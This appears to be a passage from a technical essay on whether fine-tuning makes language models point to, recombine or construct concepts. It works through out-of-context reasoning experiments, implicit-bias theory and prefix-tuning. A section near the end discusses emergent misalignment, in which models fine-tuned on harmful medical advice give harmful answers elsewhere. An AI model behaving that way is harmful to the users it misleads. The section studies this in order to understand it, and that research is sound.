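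To test whether the model succeeded only because its pretraining text was full of functions like x + 14, the researchers reran the experiment with 20 functions that added or subtracted constants, most of them large, and inputs from −1999 to 1998. The model still gave definitions and inverses, even for x + 883. Memorising individual answers can't account for this. About 48,000 single-function examples were spread over 20 functions and 3,998 inputs, an average of 0.6 per function-input pair. With random sampling, about e^(−0.6), or 55%, of the possible inputs to any one function never appeared in its single-function examples. The x + 883 result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because that function was one of those that also appeared in combined examples, which gave the model more practice with it.

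Still, as with x − 176, fine-tuning only had to combine an operation and a number that the model already had. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for simple functions, and their results suggest that unchanged pretrained weights can compute such functions when given a trained vector, at least in Gemma. Larger constants make it less likely that the model had seen the exact function before, but they aren't evidence that it needed a new kind of variable.

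Some failures are harder to fit into this account. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, which seems no more difficult. Its wrong answers were often x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number but couldn't identify which one. Treutlein and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including how text is split into tokens, interference from the other functions, and noise. They also found that some codenames, such as those starting with "py", led the model to reply with the text Python prints for a function object instead of a definition. These explanations are all compatible with an old concept that the model reads out unreliably.

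The test also makes constructed variables hard to find. To pass, the model must write a short definition of the function or choose one from a list, so the function must have a short definition in familiar terms. A constructed variable with no link to words would look like poor learning. The successes in Functions are therefore mostly cases where the model learned something that old concepts can express.

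Evans, who co-wrote *Connecting the Dots*, responded to the objection that fine-tuning merely maps a name to something already in the weights in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He said that the models learned a wide range of functions, including ones with large constants and an unusual mixture of two functions. But he also thought that a model might represent a function's codename much as it would represent 3x + 1 if someone wrote that in the prompt, and that this could be why it can put the function into words. The range of functions therefore shows how flexible the mapping is, but Evans did not claim that it rules the mapping out.

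### Coins and the evidence in one flip

A coin's bias seems a better candidate for a new variable, because no single example reveals it. In the Coins task, each training example was a Python program whose output depended on one flip of a coin called KLS, MPQ, PKR or SQM. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half.

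A single flip barely distinguishes these two cases. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.7, and a tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.3/0.2. We can measure the strength of evidence by the natural logarithm of these factors, in units called nats, so that evidence which doubles the odds is worth 0.69 nats. If the true probability is 0.7, the average evidence for it from one flip is

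0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028 nats.

If the true probability is 0.8, the same calculation gives about 0.026. At these rates, the average evidence reaches odds of 9 to 1 after around 80 flips. But some sequences of flips are misleading, and Treutlein and colleagues calculated that even the best decision rule therefore needs 122 flips to be right 90% of the time. It needs 200 to be right 95% of the time. The training data contained 1,500 flips of each coin, worth about 40 nats, which was plenty of evidence for a model that could add it up.

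The exact bias of the coin used in fine-tuning affected the models' answers to questions they hadn't been trained on. When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model gave 0.8 the higher probability, including those trained on 0.7, but the models trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Guessing would classify at least 22 of 24 correctly only about twice in 100,000 attempts. However, the researchers recovered the bias by comparing models, and a person who simply asked one of the models trained on 0.7 would have got the wrong answer.

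A simple variable can add up weak evidence. A model could have one adjustable number s for a coin and predict heads with probability p = σ(s). After each flip, gradient descent changes s by η(y − p), where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and η is the step size. Heads raise s and tails lower it, and on average these changes cancel when p equals the coin's true bias. Training therefore makes s summarise thousands of flips wherever it sits in the model, whether s is a new variable or a connection to an old concept such as "usually lands heads".

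The model might also have learned many separate probabilities instead of one per coin. The training data used 15 kinds of program. Some printed the result of the flip, some printed whether a bet had succeeded, and others answered yes or no when asked if the coin had landed tails. With four coins, that makes 60 combinations, each with 100 examples, and a model that learned 60 unrelated probabilities could have predicted the data just as well. GPT-3.5's answers to questions that weren't in the training data are evidence against this. It did better than the baseline at saying which side a coin favoured, choosing a sensible bet, and picking the coin most likely to land on a given side, all of which required something that the different programs had in common. But it failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, which should be easy for a model with a clean variable for bias. GPT-4 did well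 on both kinds of question.

Both models also learned biases that were much too strong. On the training programs, they gave an average probability of about 0.97 to outcomes that happened 80% of the time, and about 0.82 to outcomes that happened 70% of the time. This is a strange result for gradient descent, because if heads comes up 80% of the time, predicting it with probability 0.97 gives an average loss of about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for calling the coin fair and 0.50 for predicting 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues suggest two explanations: OpenAI's earlier training on human feedback, which tends to make models' probabilities too extreme, or some undisclosed feature of its fine-tuning service. Whatever the cause, the overshoot is a reason to be careful about treating the models' stated biases as a measure of what plain gradient descent had learned.

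The researchers also rescored the stated biases against these exaggerated values, in case the models were accurately reporting biases they had learned wrongly. When the models had to write the bias in code, GPT-4's score improved and GPT-3.5's got worse. We would expect GPT-4's result, but not GPT-3.5's, if a model's predictions and descriptions came from the same variable.

Coins therefore fits recombining best. "An 80% chance of heads" is a familiar idea, and attaching a probability to the name KLS sets a new value on an existing scale. For GPT-3.5, pointing to a rough category such as "favours heads" would explain much of the result, although the difference between the 0.7 and 0.8 models shows it also learned something about degree. Deciding between recombining and pointing would require looking in an open model for a direction that orders coins by bias, and checking whether the same direction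 orders the phrases "60% chance", "70% chance" and "80% chance" before any fine-tuning.

### Parity and its shortcuts

Computer scientists regard Parity Learning as a hard problem. The researchers gave random names to eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each training example asked for the sum of four, five or six variables modulo 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The task is difficult because changing any one variable in the sum reverses the answer. If a model knows every variable in a sum except one, and that one is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model can still do no better than guessing. Learning a few values therefore does little to improve the model's answers until it knows the others they appear with.

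When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly for a variable's value, it gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with a baseline of at most about 50%. It could also use the variables in other tasks, such as dividing one by 3, inserting one into text, or choosing which of two words a program would print. For some of these tests, the researchers first showed the model solved examples with other variables, because fine-tuning had left it inclined to answer everything with 0 or 1. The examples showed the format but did not reveal the hidden values.

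The task was easier than standard parity problems, though, because the researchers drew the variables with replacement. A name could appear twice in the same sum, and two copies of the same variable always cancel, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are both even. Of the 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five names, 5,888 (736 for each of the eight variables), or 18%, reduce to a single variable after cancelling. About a third of the 32,000 examples had five names, so around 1,900 of them revealed the value of one variable to any model that had learned to cancel repeats. More than half of the four-name sums reduced to a comparison between two variables. A model could learn a few values from the easy examples and use them to work out the rest.

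The five-name sums were also the only ones that could fully determine the variables' values. In a sum of four or six names, swapping all the 0s and 1s changes the total by an even number, so the parity stays the same. A model that learned all eight values reversed would still get about two thirds of the training examples right. If GPT-3.5 had learned only which variables had the same value, it would have scored about 50% when asked for their values, so its 80% score depended on the five-name examples.

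The values were only 0 and 1, and programming texts in pretraining cover what to do with a variable equal to 1. Fine-tuning had to match each new name to one of these familiar values. This is clearly a case of pointing, even though the search was harder than in Locations, because an inference can be difficult without its answer being a new concept.

The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 with LoRA. The smaller model was better at stating the variables' values, while the larger one was better at using them in text and in programs that chose between two words. If each name simply activated an existing representation of 0 or 1, we might expect the larger model, with its better readouts, to do better on every task. The two models may have learned the values equally well but differed in how much fine-tuning disrupted their other behavior. Because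 Llama's weights are public, this is one of the few results in the paper that outside researchers could investigate with probes.

### A hidden variable without a name

In the other tasks, fine-tuning can attach what it learns to a codename. Treutlein and colleagues designed Mixture of Functions to have no codename. In each run, they chose two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and x modulo 2. Each training example gave a neutral instruction, such as "Compute the output for the given input", followed by three inputs with their outputs, all computed with the same one of the two functions. Nothing in the example named a function or mentioned that there were two. The first output was usually enough to identify the function, but before seeing it, the model could do no better than split its probability evenly between two answers.

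GPT-3.5 learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly but was poor at picking the two functions from the list of five. It also did better than the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest possible output was. It is hard to see how the model managed any of this if fine-tuning can only link a name to a concept formed in pretraining.

Defenders of the pointing view can reply that the connection doesn't have to start from a name. Fine-tuning could link the general look of the prompt, or even any input at all, to the two functions. The test setup would have made such a link easier to use. Before asking the model which functions it could have been using, the researchers showed it a prompt in the training format with the outputs blanked out, because they found that this helped. They varied the format and left labels such as "x =" out of half the training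 examples, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed token to store the information, but the overall pattern of an instruction followed by numbers remained. Evans also said in the interview that the model could embed something in the prompt even without a consistent name. He described the task as a way to rule out certain theories, in particular that a hidden variable needs a name, and didn't regard the results as impressive.

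The question about the number of functions is weaker evidence than the others. The right answer was two in every run, so the researchers couldn't compare a model trained on two functions with one trained on three. Instead, they compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, which for GPT-3.5 gave the right answer about 20% of the time. A fine-tuned model that had merely become more inclined to answer "2" would have beaten that baseline.

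Memorisation also explains part of the gap between prediction and description. With 198 possible inputs and two functions, there were only 396 input-output pairs to learn, and the model saw each about 45 times. It could have learned much of this table without representing either function, and so predicted almost perfectly while being unable to describe the rule well. A weak link to the two old functions, combined with strong memorisation of the pairs, would produce roughly the results the researchers saw. So would a newly constructed variable with poor connections to language, and the published tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

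A constructed variable here would be a representation of the pair itself, "either x − 1 or 3x, with equal probability". The model doesn't need one, because two old concepts, each active at half strength, would give the right split of probabilities. To distinguish these possibilities, one could train a model on three or four functions with unequal probabilities, then ask it about both the functions and their probabilities. If it answered accurately, it would have learned more about the mixture than a list of its members.

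### When predictions and definitions disagree

If fine-tuning only points to concepts formed in pretraining, models that predict a function's values better should also define it better. After publishing the paper, the researchers tested this on the Functions task. For each pair of fine-tuned model and function, they compared how well the model predicted values for inputs outside the training range with how often it defined the function correctly. The correlation was only about 0.16, so a linear fit on one score would explain less than 3% of the variation in the other.

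They also examined one model's answers about the function 1.75x. For inputs outside the training range, the model gave the right value 82% of the time. It predicted well between −100 and 100, and most of its errors were on inputs below −100. But its definitions were nearly all wrong. Of the 21 that the researchers listed, six were printed function objects with memory addresses, three were blank, and none was 1.75x. Most of the others multiplied x by another number, such as 1.5, 2, 2.8 or 15.72. Three gave 3.5x, which is exactly twice the right answer and may be a coincidence. The model's predictions matched the true function far better than they matched its own definitions.

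This is the best evidence in the set of tasks against a single shared variable. Memorised pairs can't explain correct values for inputs that never appeared in training. To get those values right so often, the model must have had something equivalent to the number 1.75 that it could calculate with. Yet when it wrote a definition, it produced the right type of function with the wrong number, as it had for x + 5. One natural interpretation is that fine-tuning formed its own way of computing 1.75x, and that only a vaguer signal, something like "multiplies by a smallish number", reached the parts of the model that write code.

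But a low correlation can arise even if there is one underlying variable, most obviously through random measurement error. If the true correlation is r and the two scores have reliabilities a and b (the share of each score's variation that isn't noise), the observed correlation is r·√(ab). Noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.8 to 0.16 only if √(ab) were 0.2. If the scores were equally reliable, four fifths of the variation in each would then be noise. That much noise seems unlikely, since the paper's tests used roughly 100 prompts per function for definitions and 50 for values outside the training range.

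Differences between the functions are a more serious problem. Some are easy to compute but hard to describe, and others are the reverse. GPT-3.5 finds it hard to multiply a large number by 1.75, but trivial to decide whether a number is even. The correlation mixes these differences with the relevant ones, between better and worse representations of the same function. Also, if most models were nearly perfect at predicting values, there would be too little variation in their predictions to compare with their definitions. Codenames that trigger a reply with a memory address lower the definition score without affecting the prediction score. A fairer test would compare the ten models on one function at a time, leave out the malformed definitions, and check whether the model that predicts 1.75x best also defines it best.

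A gap between predicting and describing can also appear without fine-tuning. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown function in the prompt. Their numerical predictions for other points often followed a clear pattern, such as a straight line or a steady rise, but the models described that pattern much less reliably in words. No weights changed, so a newly constructed variable can't explain the gap. Putting a numerical pattern into words appears to be a fragile skill in itself, and fine-tuned models would have the same weakness.

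However, fine-tuning can make the gap much wider. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to avoid five ingredients when it wrote about dishes. The share of answers that complied rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list its constraints, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. A linear probe predicted which ingredients the model would avoid only 6.4 percentage points better than guessing from how often it avoided each one, and did so for only two of the five. So there was little sign of a distinct internal variable for each constraint. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients, produced the same compliance and even worse reporting, apparently by teaching it to suppress particular words. Training had changed what the model did without forming a concept that it could report.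 The same could be true of the calculation that gave the right values for 1.75x. If so, the calculation would be new, but it would hardly be a new concept in the sense that matters for City 50337.

### Harder functions

The constructing view has a good argument in principle, but the evidence is mostly compatible with recombining, mainly because of the hidden variables chosen. Simple functions, probabilities and binary values are easy to check, but a pretrained model can already express all of them. To get round this, Evans suggested in the interview first training a model to represent and predict a complicated function that it initially handles badly, then testing whether it becomes better at learning and describing that function in the *Connecting the Dots* setting. If the first stage makes the second possible, then fine-tuning has supplied a missing part. The experiment would also test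 stacking fairly directly, because the second stage would build on a variable from the first.

This experiment still seems to be missing from the literature. Evans's 2026 reading list includes four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning, and none of them tests a harder function task. The main follow-up on Functions, Wang and colleagues' work on Gemma, used only simple functions such as 3x + 2. The adapters that failed in that work were the all-layer ones, which had the most freedom to construct something.

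Abstract relations can also make the task harder without arithmetic. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on statements such as a < b and b < c, then asked about consequences such as a < c with no help in the prompt. They trained only the embeddings of the new symbols, so any correct answer had to rely on the model's existing grasp of order, equality or inclusion. A further experiment could compare this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The comparison would be informative for invented relations, with rules that no familiar relation obeys. If new embeddings were enough for "less than" but only ordinary fine-tuning could handle an invented relation, that would be hard to explain unless fine-tuning had constructed a new variable.

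A suitable function should be easy to learn from examples but have no short definition in terms the model already knows. One option is a score that depends on a dozen features with random weights, like the alloy score in the background section or the random preference weights that other researchers have used. Asking the model to define such a score would be of little use, since even a perfect answer would be a list of numbers. A better test is whether the model can rank new items by the score. If it can, probes and the frozen-model test could help show whether fine-tuning constructed the variable. Because each item needs a different score, researchers would have to let the vector's strength vary from item to item in the frozen-model test. Otherwise, a failure would only show that one constant vector can't give many different answers.

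## Why gradient descent favours a representation that already exists

A model can usually fit its fine-tuning data in several ways, such as pointing to an old concept, constructing a new variable or memorising the examples. The starting weights and the way gradient descent changes them determine which solution training reaches. Researchers call the tendency to reach some solutions rather than others an implicit bias. Much of the argument that fine-tuning points to old concepts depends on this bias, because fine-tuning may rarely construct a new variable when an old one is available, even if it is able to.

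### Moving a point on an existing map

Suppose a model has a flat map and a frozen readout that computes the distance from any point v on the map to three known cities, at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 6). A codename stands for a hidden city at (3, 4), whose true distances from the three are 5, 6.40 and 3.61. Training starts with the codename at v = (4, 3), which is 5 from all three cities, and changes only v.

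Half the summed squared error is then 1.96. For each known city, the gradient with respect to v is the error in the distance times the unit vector from that city to v. The distance to the first city is already right, so its gradient is zero. The second distance is 1.40 too short and the third is 1.39 too long, and each contributes a gradient of about (1.12, −0.84). These two gradients point the same way because v starts halfway between the two cities, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. A step of size 0.5 subtracts half their sum from v and moves it to about (2.88, 3.84), where the loss is 0.02. A second step moves it to (2.94, 3.92).

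The codename's two coordinates determine its distance to every place on the map, including places that never came up in training. For a city at (0, 10), the first step reduces the predicted distance from 8.06 to 6.80, and the correct value is 6.71. If a national border runs along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal, the same step also moves the codename into the right country. Any existing readout from position to country, or from country to food, then gives a better answer than before, much as GPT-3.5 could name dishes after training on distances.

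If a model instead stores each distance as a separate number, the same step halves each error, so the loss only falls to 0.49 and the prediction for (0, 10) doesn't change. The shared point learns faster because the errors from different examples add up in the same two numbers.

The example's simplifications favour the pointing view. The step size happens to suit the map, and a real codename has no separate point that training can move on its own. Its activations come from weights that also serve other words, and gradient descent can lower the loss by changing weights that bypass the map. Trained steering vectors are the closest real counterpart to the example.

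### When the readout is missing

Suppose the output is w·u, where u measures how strongly the codename activates a feature and w measures how strongly the readout responds to that feature. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − wu)², so the gradient on u has size (1 − wu)·w. If u starts at 0.01 and the readout is in place, with w = 1, the gradient is about 0.99. If the readout is nearly absent, with w = 0.01, the gradient is about 0.01. The error, 1 − wu, is almost the same in both cases, but backpropagation multiplies it by w, so a weak readout shrinks the gradient on u.

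Gradient descent can still learn the new route, but it starts slowly. The gradient on w grows as u grows, and the gradient on u grows as w grows. With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by about 10% per step at first, and the output passes 0.5 after 48 steps, compared with 7 when the readout is already in place. The weights would never move only if both were exactly zero.

A model that has both routes at once is a better comparison for fine-tuning. Suppose the target is 1 and the output is a + wu, where a is the activation of an old feature whose readout is fixed at 1, and wu is the contribution of the new route. All three numbers start at 0.01. The old route removes most of the error within a few dozen steps, which leaves little error to train the new route. If the steps are small and training runs until the error is gone, a ends at about 0.999 while u and w reach only 0.027 each, so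 the new route supplies less than a thousandth of the output.

So the old route dominates here because it removes most of the error before the new route has grown much. If the old route could fit only part of the data, some error would remain, and the new route would keep growing until it fit the rest. This suggests that fine-tuning constructs a new variable mainly when existing features leave an error that persists. They leave very little when the hidden variable is Paris or a function such as x + 14.

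### The cost of an unused feature

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, turned this kind of competition into an exact rule for a very simple model, the diagonal linear network. The network multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is a product of two weights, one per layer, like wu above. (A second pair of weights, which the network subtracts, allows negative coefficients.)

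In their set-up, the network first learns an auxiliary task, which plays the part of pretraining. The researchers then reset the second-layer weights to a constant γ, set the network's output to zero, and trained it on the main task. When there are more features than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the main task perfectly. Lippl and Lindsey showed that gradient descent with very small steps picks the set with the lowest value of

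Σ_d s_d · q(2β_d / s_d), where s_d = |β_d^aux| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Here d indexes the features, β_d is feature d's coefficient after fine-tuning, and β_d^aux is its coefficient after pretraining, so |β_d^aux| is its pretrained strength. The function arcsinh, the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, grows like a logarithm for large inputs. The penalty follows from the starting weights and the training procedure, without being added to the loss, provided that pretraining began with tiny weights and both stages reached zero training error.

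Suppose γ² = 0.01 and the main task needs a coefficient of 1. For a feature of pretrained strength 1, s is 1.01, the input to q is about 1.98, q is about 0.917, and the penalty is 0.93. For a feature that pretraining left unused, s is 0.01, the input to q is 200, q is about 862, and the penalty is 8.6.

| Pretrained strength | Cost of a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 |
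| 0 | 8.6 |

The unused feature carries about nine times the penalty of the feature of strength 1, so training has a strong but limited preference for the existing feature. The choice depends on the total penalty over all the features a solution uses. Nine old features of strength 1, each with a coefficient of 1, have a total penalty of 8.3, and ten have a total of 9.3. Training would therefore choose a single unused feature if it could replace ten such old ones. By loose analogy, training should recombine existing features for x − 176, which needs an operation and a number, but could favour a new feature for a score that depends on dozens of ingredients.

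### Lazy, rich and in between

The penalty depends on a feature's pretrained strength. When that strength is large compared with the coefficient required, the penalty is close to β_d²/|β_d^aux|. Researchers call this the lazy regime, because the features stay nearly the same and fine-tuning mostly changes their weights. Squaring penalises large coefficients heavily, so training tends to use many existing features with smaller coefficients. When the pretrained strength is very small, the penalty is roughly proportional to |β_d|, and training tends to use a few features with large coefficients. In this rich regime, pretraining has little influence on which features those are.

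Lippl and Lindsey measured where a feature lies between the lazy and rich cases using the ℓ-order, which is roughly the percentage by which the penalty rises when the feature's coefficient rises by 1%. It is 2 in the fully lazy case and 1 in the fully rich one. In the example above, it is about 1.9 for the feature of strength 1 and 1.2 for the unused one. A second measure, feature dependence, is roughly the percentage change in the penalty when the feature's pretrained strength rises by 1%, and it ranges from −1 to 0. For the penalties they studied, the two measures always add up to 1, so a stronger preference for few features comes with a weaker preference for pretrained ones.

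A regime called nested feature selection lies between the extremes. In this regime, training relies on a few of the features that pretraining formed and ignores the rest. It is probably the best match for City 50337, because a language model has an enormous number of features and the distance task needs very few of them.

Their simulations show that a network can reuse old features and learn new ones in the same run. In one simulation, the auxiliary and main tasks each depended on 40 of the 1,000 input features, and the tasks had 20 or 30 of these in common. Fine-tuned networks did better than networks trained on the main task from scratch, so they were reusing old features. They also did better than networks in which only the second layer could change, which suggests that they were learning the missing features too.

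In networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, fine-tuning helped even when the old features pointed only approximately in the direction the main task needed (a cosine similarity of 0.9). The network could start from an old feature and turn it. The distinction between pointing and constructing fits this case badly, since the final feature differs from the old one but depends on it. The benefit disappeared when the main task's features were much weaker than the old ones. The theory behind these networks is also less secure, because Lippl and Lindsey assumed a penalty on changes to the weights instead of deriving one from gradient descent.

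### How far the theory carries to transformers

The exact penalties don't carry over to a language model. A diagonal linear network cannot compute a new feature from old ones, so a "new" feature is an input that pretraining ignored. The theory also assumes squared error, training until no error is left, and a second layer that is reset before fine-tuning. Language models train on log-probability, often see each fine-tuning example only once, and keep their readouts. Keeping the readouts probably makes reuse even more likely, because a working readout produced the large gradient in the example with w and u.

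Lippl and Lindsey tested some predictions on larger networks that classify images, pretraining them on 98 categories and fine-tuning them on two others. In a convolutional network, shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy, and the fine-tuned network then used a smaller set of dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining, as nested feature selection predicts. Vision transformers showed the same pattern without any shrinking, and rescaling their weights in either direction made them worse. These results are encouraging for applying the theory to transformers, though the number of dimensions a network uses is weak evidence of which concepts it uses.

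A later extension suggests that gradient descent's preference for old features depends on the initial weights and the amount of pretraining data. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) allowed the weights before pretraining to be any size and the two layers to differ in size. They found that the relative size of the layers affects how much a network reuses old features rather than learning new ones. If the weights before pretraining are large enough, pretraining has no effect on which solution fine-tuning finds. Pretraining on too little data also weakens reuse, because the old features are too inaccurate to help much.

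Anguita and colleagues used a small transformer to compare fine-tuning tasks that could reuse features from pretraining with tasks that might need new ones. They pretrained it to add and multiply numbers modulo 33, 145 and 194 (giving the remainder after dividing by one of these), then fine-tuned it on nine moduli. Some of the new moduli shared prime factors with the pretraining moduli. For example, the remainder of a number modulo 55 depends only on its remainders modulo 5 and 11, and pretraining had involved both, since 145 is 5 × 29 and 33 is 3 × 11. A network that had formed separate features for 5 and 11 could recombine them. The moduli 49, 127 and 169 shared no prime factor with the pretraining moduli, and they were noticeably harder for the network to learn in the 32,000 steps of fine-tuning.

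We would expect this result if learning a missing feature takes more training than reusing an old one. But two of the three unfamiliar moduli are also larger than any of the new moduli with familiar factors, so there were more possible answers to learn. The researchers compared errors, not the features inside the network, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning on 49 eventually formed a feature for 7.

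### A bias towards shared structure

Gradient descent can also favour a shared variable that pretraining did not supply. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this in five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the models on invented people, each with one of five facts (such as the city they live in) and the implication paired with it (such as the language they speak). The training data included both for a fifth of the people and only the fact for the rest, and the researchers tested whether the models could supply the missing implications.

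When the pairs matched the real world, as with Paris and French, all five models did almost perfectly. The researchers then tried unrelated pairs, such as countries with programming languages or sports with kinds of music, and also matched cities with the wrong languages. The models often learned these too, from as few as four complete examples per pair. A model that has learned that people from one country code in Java will hallucinate that a new person from that country does too. Huang and colleagues argue that both the good and the bad inferences come from one mechanism, which is associating things that occur together.

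The scores support this unevenly. Each score is the average rank of the right implication among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. A model that knew the answer was one of the five implications, but not which, would average 2. On the four sets of unreal pairs, 17 of the 20 averages were better than 2, but some only slightly. Qwen 2 averaged 4.55 on the mismatched cities and languages, where the real language competes with the one in the training data. Every model learned real pairs more reliably than unreal ones, so old associations evidently helped. The results on unreal pairs show that fine-tuning can add a general rule that pretraining lacked, though the concepts the rule connected, such as a country and Java, were already familiar.

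The theory explains why the small network from their paper could generalise only with separate output and value matrices. A simplified case has two people, Ana and Ben. Training states that both live in Paris and that Ana speaks French, and is silent about Ben's language. Put the strengths of these associations in a table:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The table with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, has x equal to 0, since any other value adds to the sum. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single merged matrix is biased towards this table, so the model never learns Ben's language. With two separate matrices whose product is the table, gradient descent instead favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. That sum is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1.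 The nuclear norm is therefore smallest when Ben is grouped with the French speakers, because the two rows are then identical and a single shared direction can produce both.

In the full version, each group has m people whose fact and implication are both in the training data and k people with only the fact. Under some regularity conditions, the model scores the right implication for each of the k people above every wrong answer by at least √(m/k) or 1, whichever is smaller. On this scale, the margin for trained answers is at least 1. When one person in four has both the fact and the implication, as in the researchers' simulation, the guaranteed margin is about 0.58. The merged model's margin between the right implication and the other implications is zero.

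The bias therefore makes a shared variable more likely than a list of separate facts. This network had no pretraining, so the variable had to be new.

Transformers and LoRA adapters both use products of separate matrices, so a similar bias could well operate in them. But the proofs cover only one layer with simplified attention, and the result for separate matrices also requires the attention pattern to stay fixed. The proofs describe where training ends up if it continues long enough, and most fine-tuning stops before that point.

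### General and narrow solutions

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one domain, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. A narrow rule, "give harmful answers to medical questions", would fit the training data as well as a general one, "give harmful answers", so emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether real models favour general solutions that pretraining has prepared.

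The lazy regime suggests why fine-tuning on harmful medical answers might also make a model harmful on unrelated prompts. Suppose the pretrained model has a general feature of strength G, which produces harmful answers on any prompt, and a medical feature of strength M, which produces them only on medical prompts. If every training prompt is medical, the features' coefficients, a and b, only have to add up to 1. Of the solutions that satisfy this, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest a²/G + b²/M, where a = G/(G + M). If the general feature is three times as strong as the medical one, a is 0.75, and three quarters of the effect carries over to unrelated prompts. Adding harmless examples from other domains would push a towards 0, limiting the effect to medical prompts.

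Gradient descent could favour the general solution in a real model if that solution needs a smaller change to the weights for the same training loss, or if it better survives small disturbances to those weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-1 LoRA adapters on only nine layers. A small change to the weights can therefore produce a broad change in behaviour, but this result doesn't show how large a change the narrow solution would have needed.

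*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions. No strong run kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If narrow solutions were as easy to reach as general ones, some schedule might have produced one, but varying the schedule explores only a small part of what training could do. The paper also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is better evidence that the spread of misalignment follows structure from pretraining.

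Different fine-tunes also seem to rely on some of the same parts of the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model and ranked the attention heads in each, the units that move information between positions, by their contribution to a direction associated with misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune. This evidence is only suggestive, because a head could rank highly each time by having a large effect on many directions, and the same head could do different things in different fine-tunes.

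*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) most directly challenges the simple gradient story. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers removed a small set of directions from the model's activations, but it still developed when they removed the same directions from the weight gradient during training, so that training couldn't write to them directly. In a similar earlier measurement that the paper describes, removing one direction from the activations at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only from the adapter's own contribution left them at 13%.

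In the map example, training reaches the right point by pushing v straight towards it. Here, training seems able to change something else, which the model's existing layers then turn into activity along the old directions. This still counts as using an old representation, and it may help explain why trained vectors for a function can look so unlike the function's ordinary activation. But it means that a large gradient along an old direction can't fully explain why training ends up using that direction.

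### What a prefix can and cannot teach

If fine-tuning only ever used what pretraining had formed, it would always be enough to freeze the weights and train extra vectors. Prefix-tuning, a widely used method of this kind, places trained vectors in front of the input at every layer, and the model attends to them as if they were extra tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out what such vectors can do to a layer of attention in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*.

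Let A_ij be the share of attention that position i originally gives to position j, and let p_i be the share that it now gives to a prefix of one vector, s. The share for position j becomes A_ij(1 − p_i). If a word gave 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the shares fall to 30% and 15%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. If t_i is the layer's original output at position i and W_V is its value matrix, the new output is

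p_i·W_V s + (1 − p_i)·t_i.

The prefix mixes a fixed vector into the old output, and the input affects only how much of that vector is mixed in. Later layers can respond to the mixture by attending differently, so a deep model is less limited. But Petrov and colleagues analysed two attention layers with nothing between them and found that each new term in the second layer's attention scores depended on at most one position in the input. Changing the weights, by contrast, can alter how pairs of positions interact.

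In one experiment, a small transformer learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning only a prefix got 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. A second small transformer learned four tasks in pretraining: sorting in either order, and adding 1 or 2 to each digit. A prefix could select any of these with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix also taught a new combination, sorting and then adding 1, with 93% accuracy. On a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, a prefix got 1%.

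These results closely match the distinction between pointing, recombining and constructing. On the counting task, a rank-1 LoRA adapter reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained values got 0%, so the prefix didn't fail for having too few. A very small change to the weights could supply a skill that the frozen model lacked.

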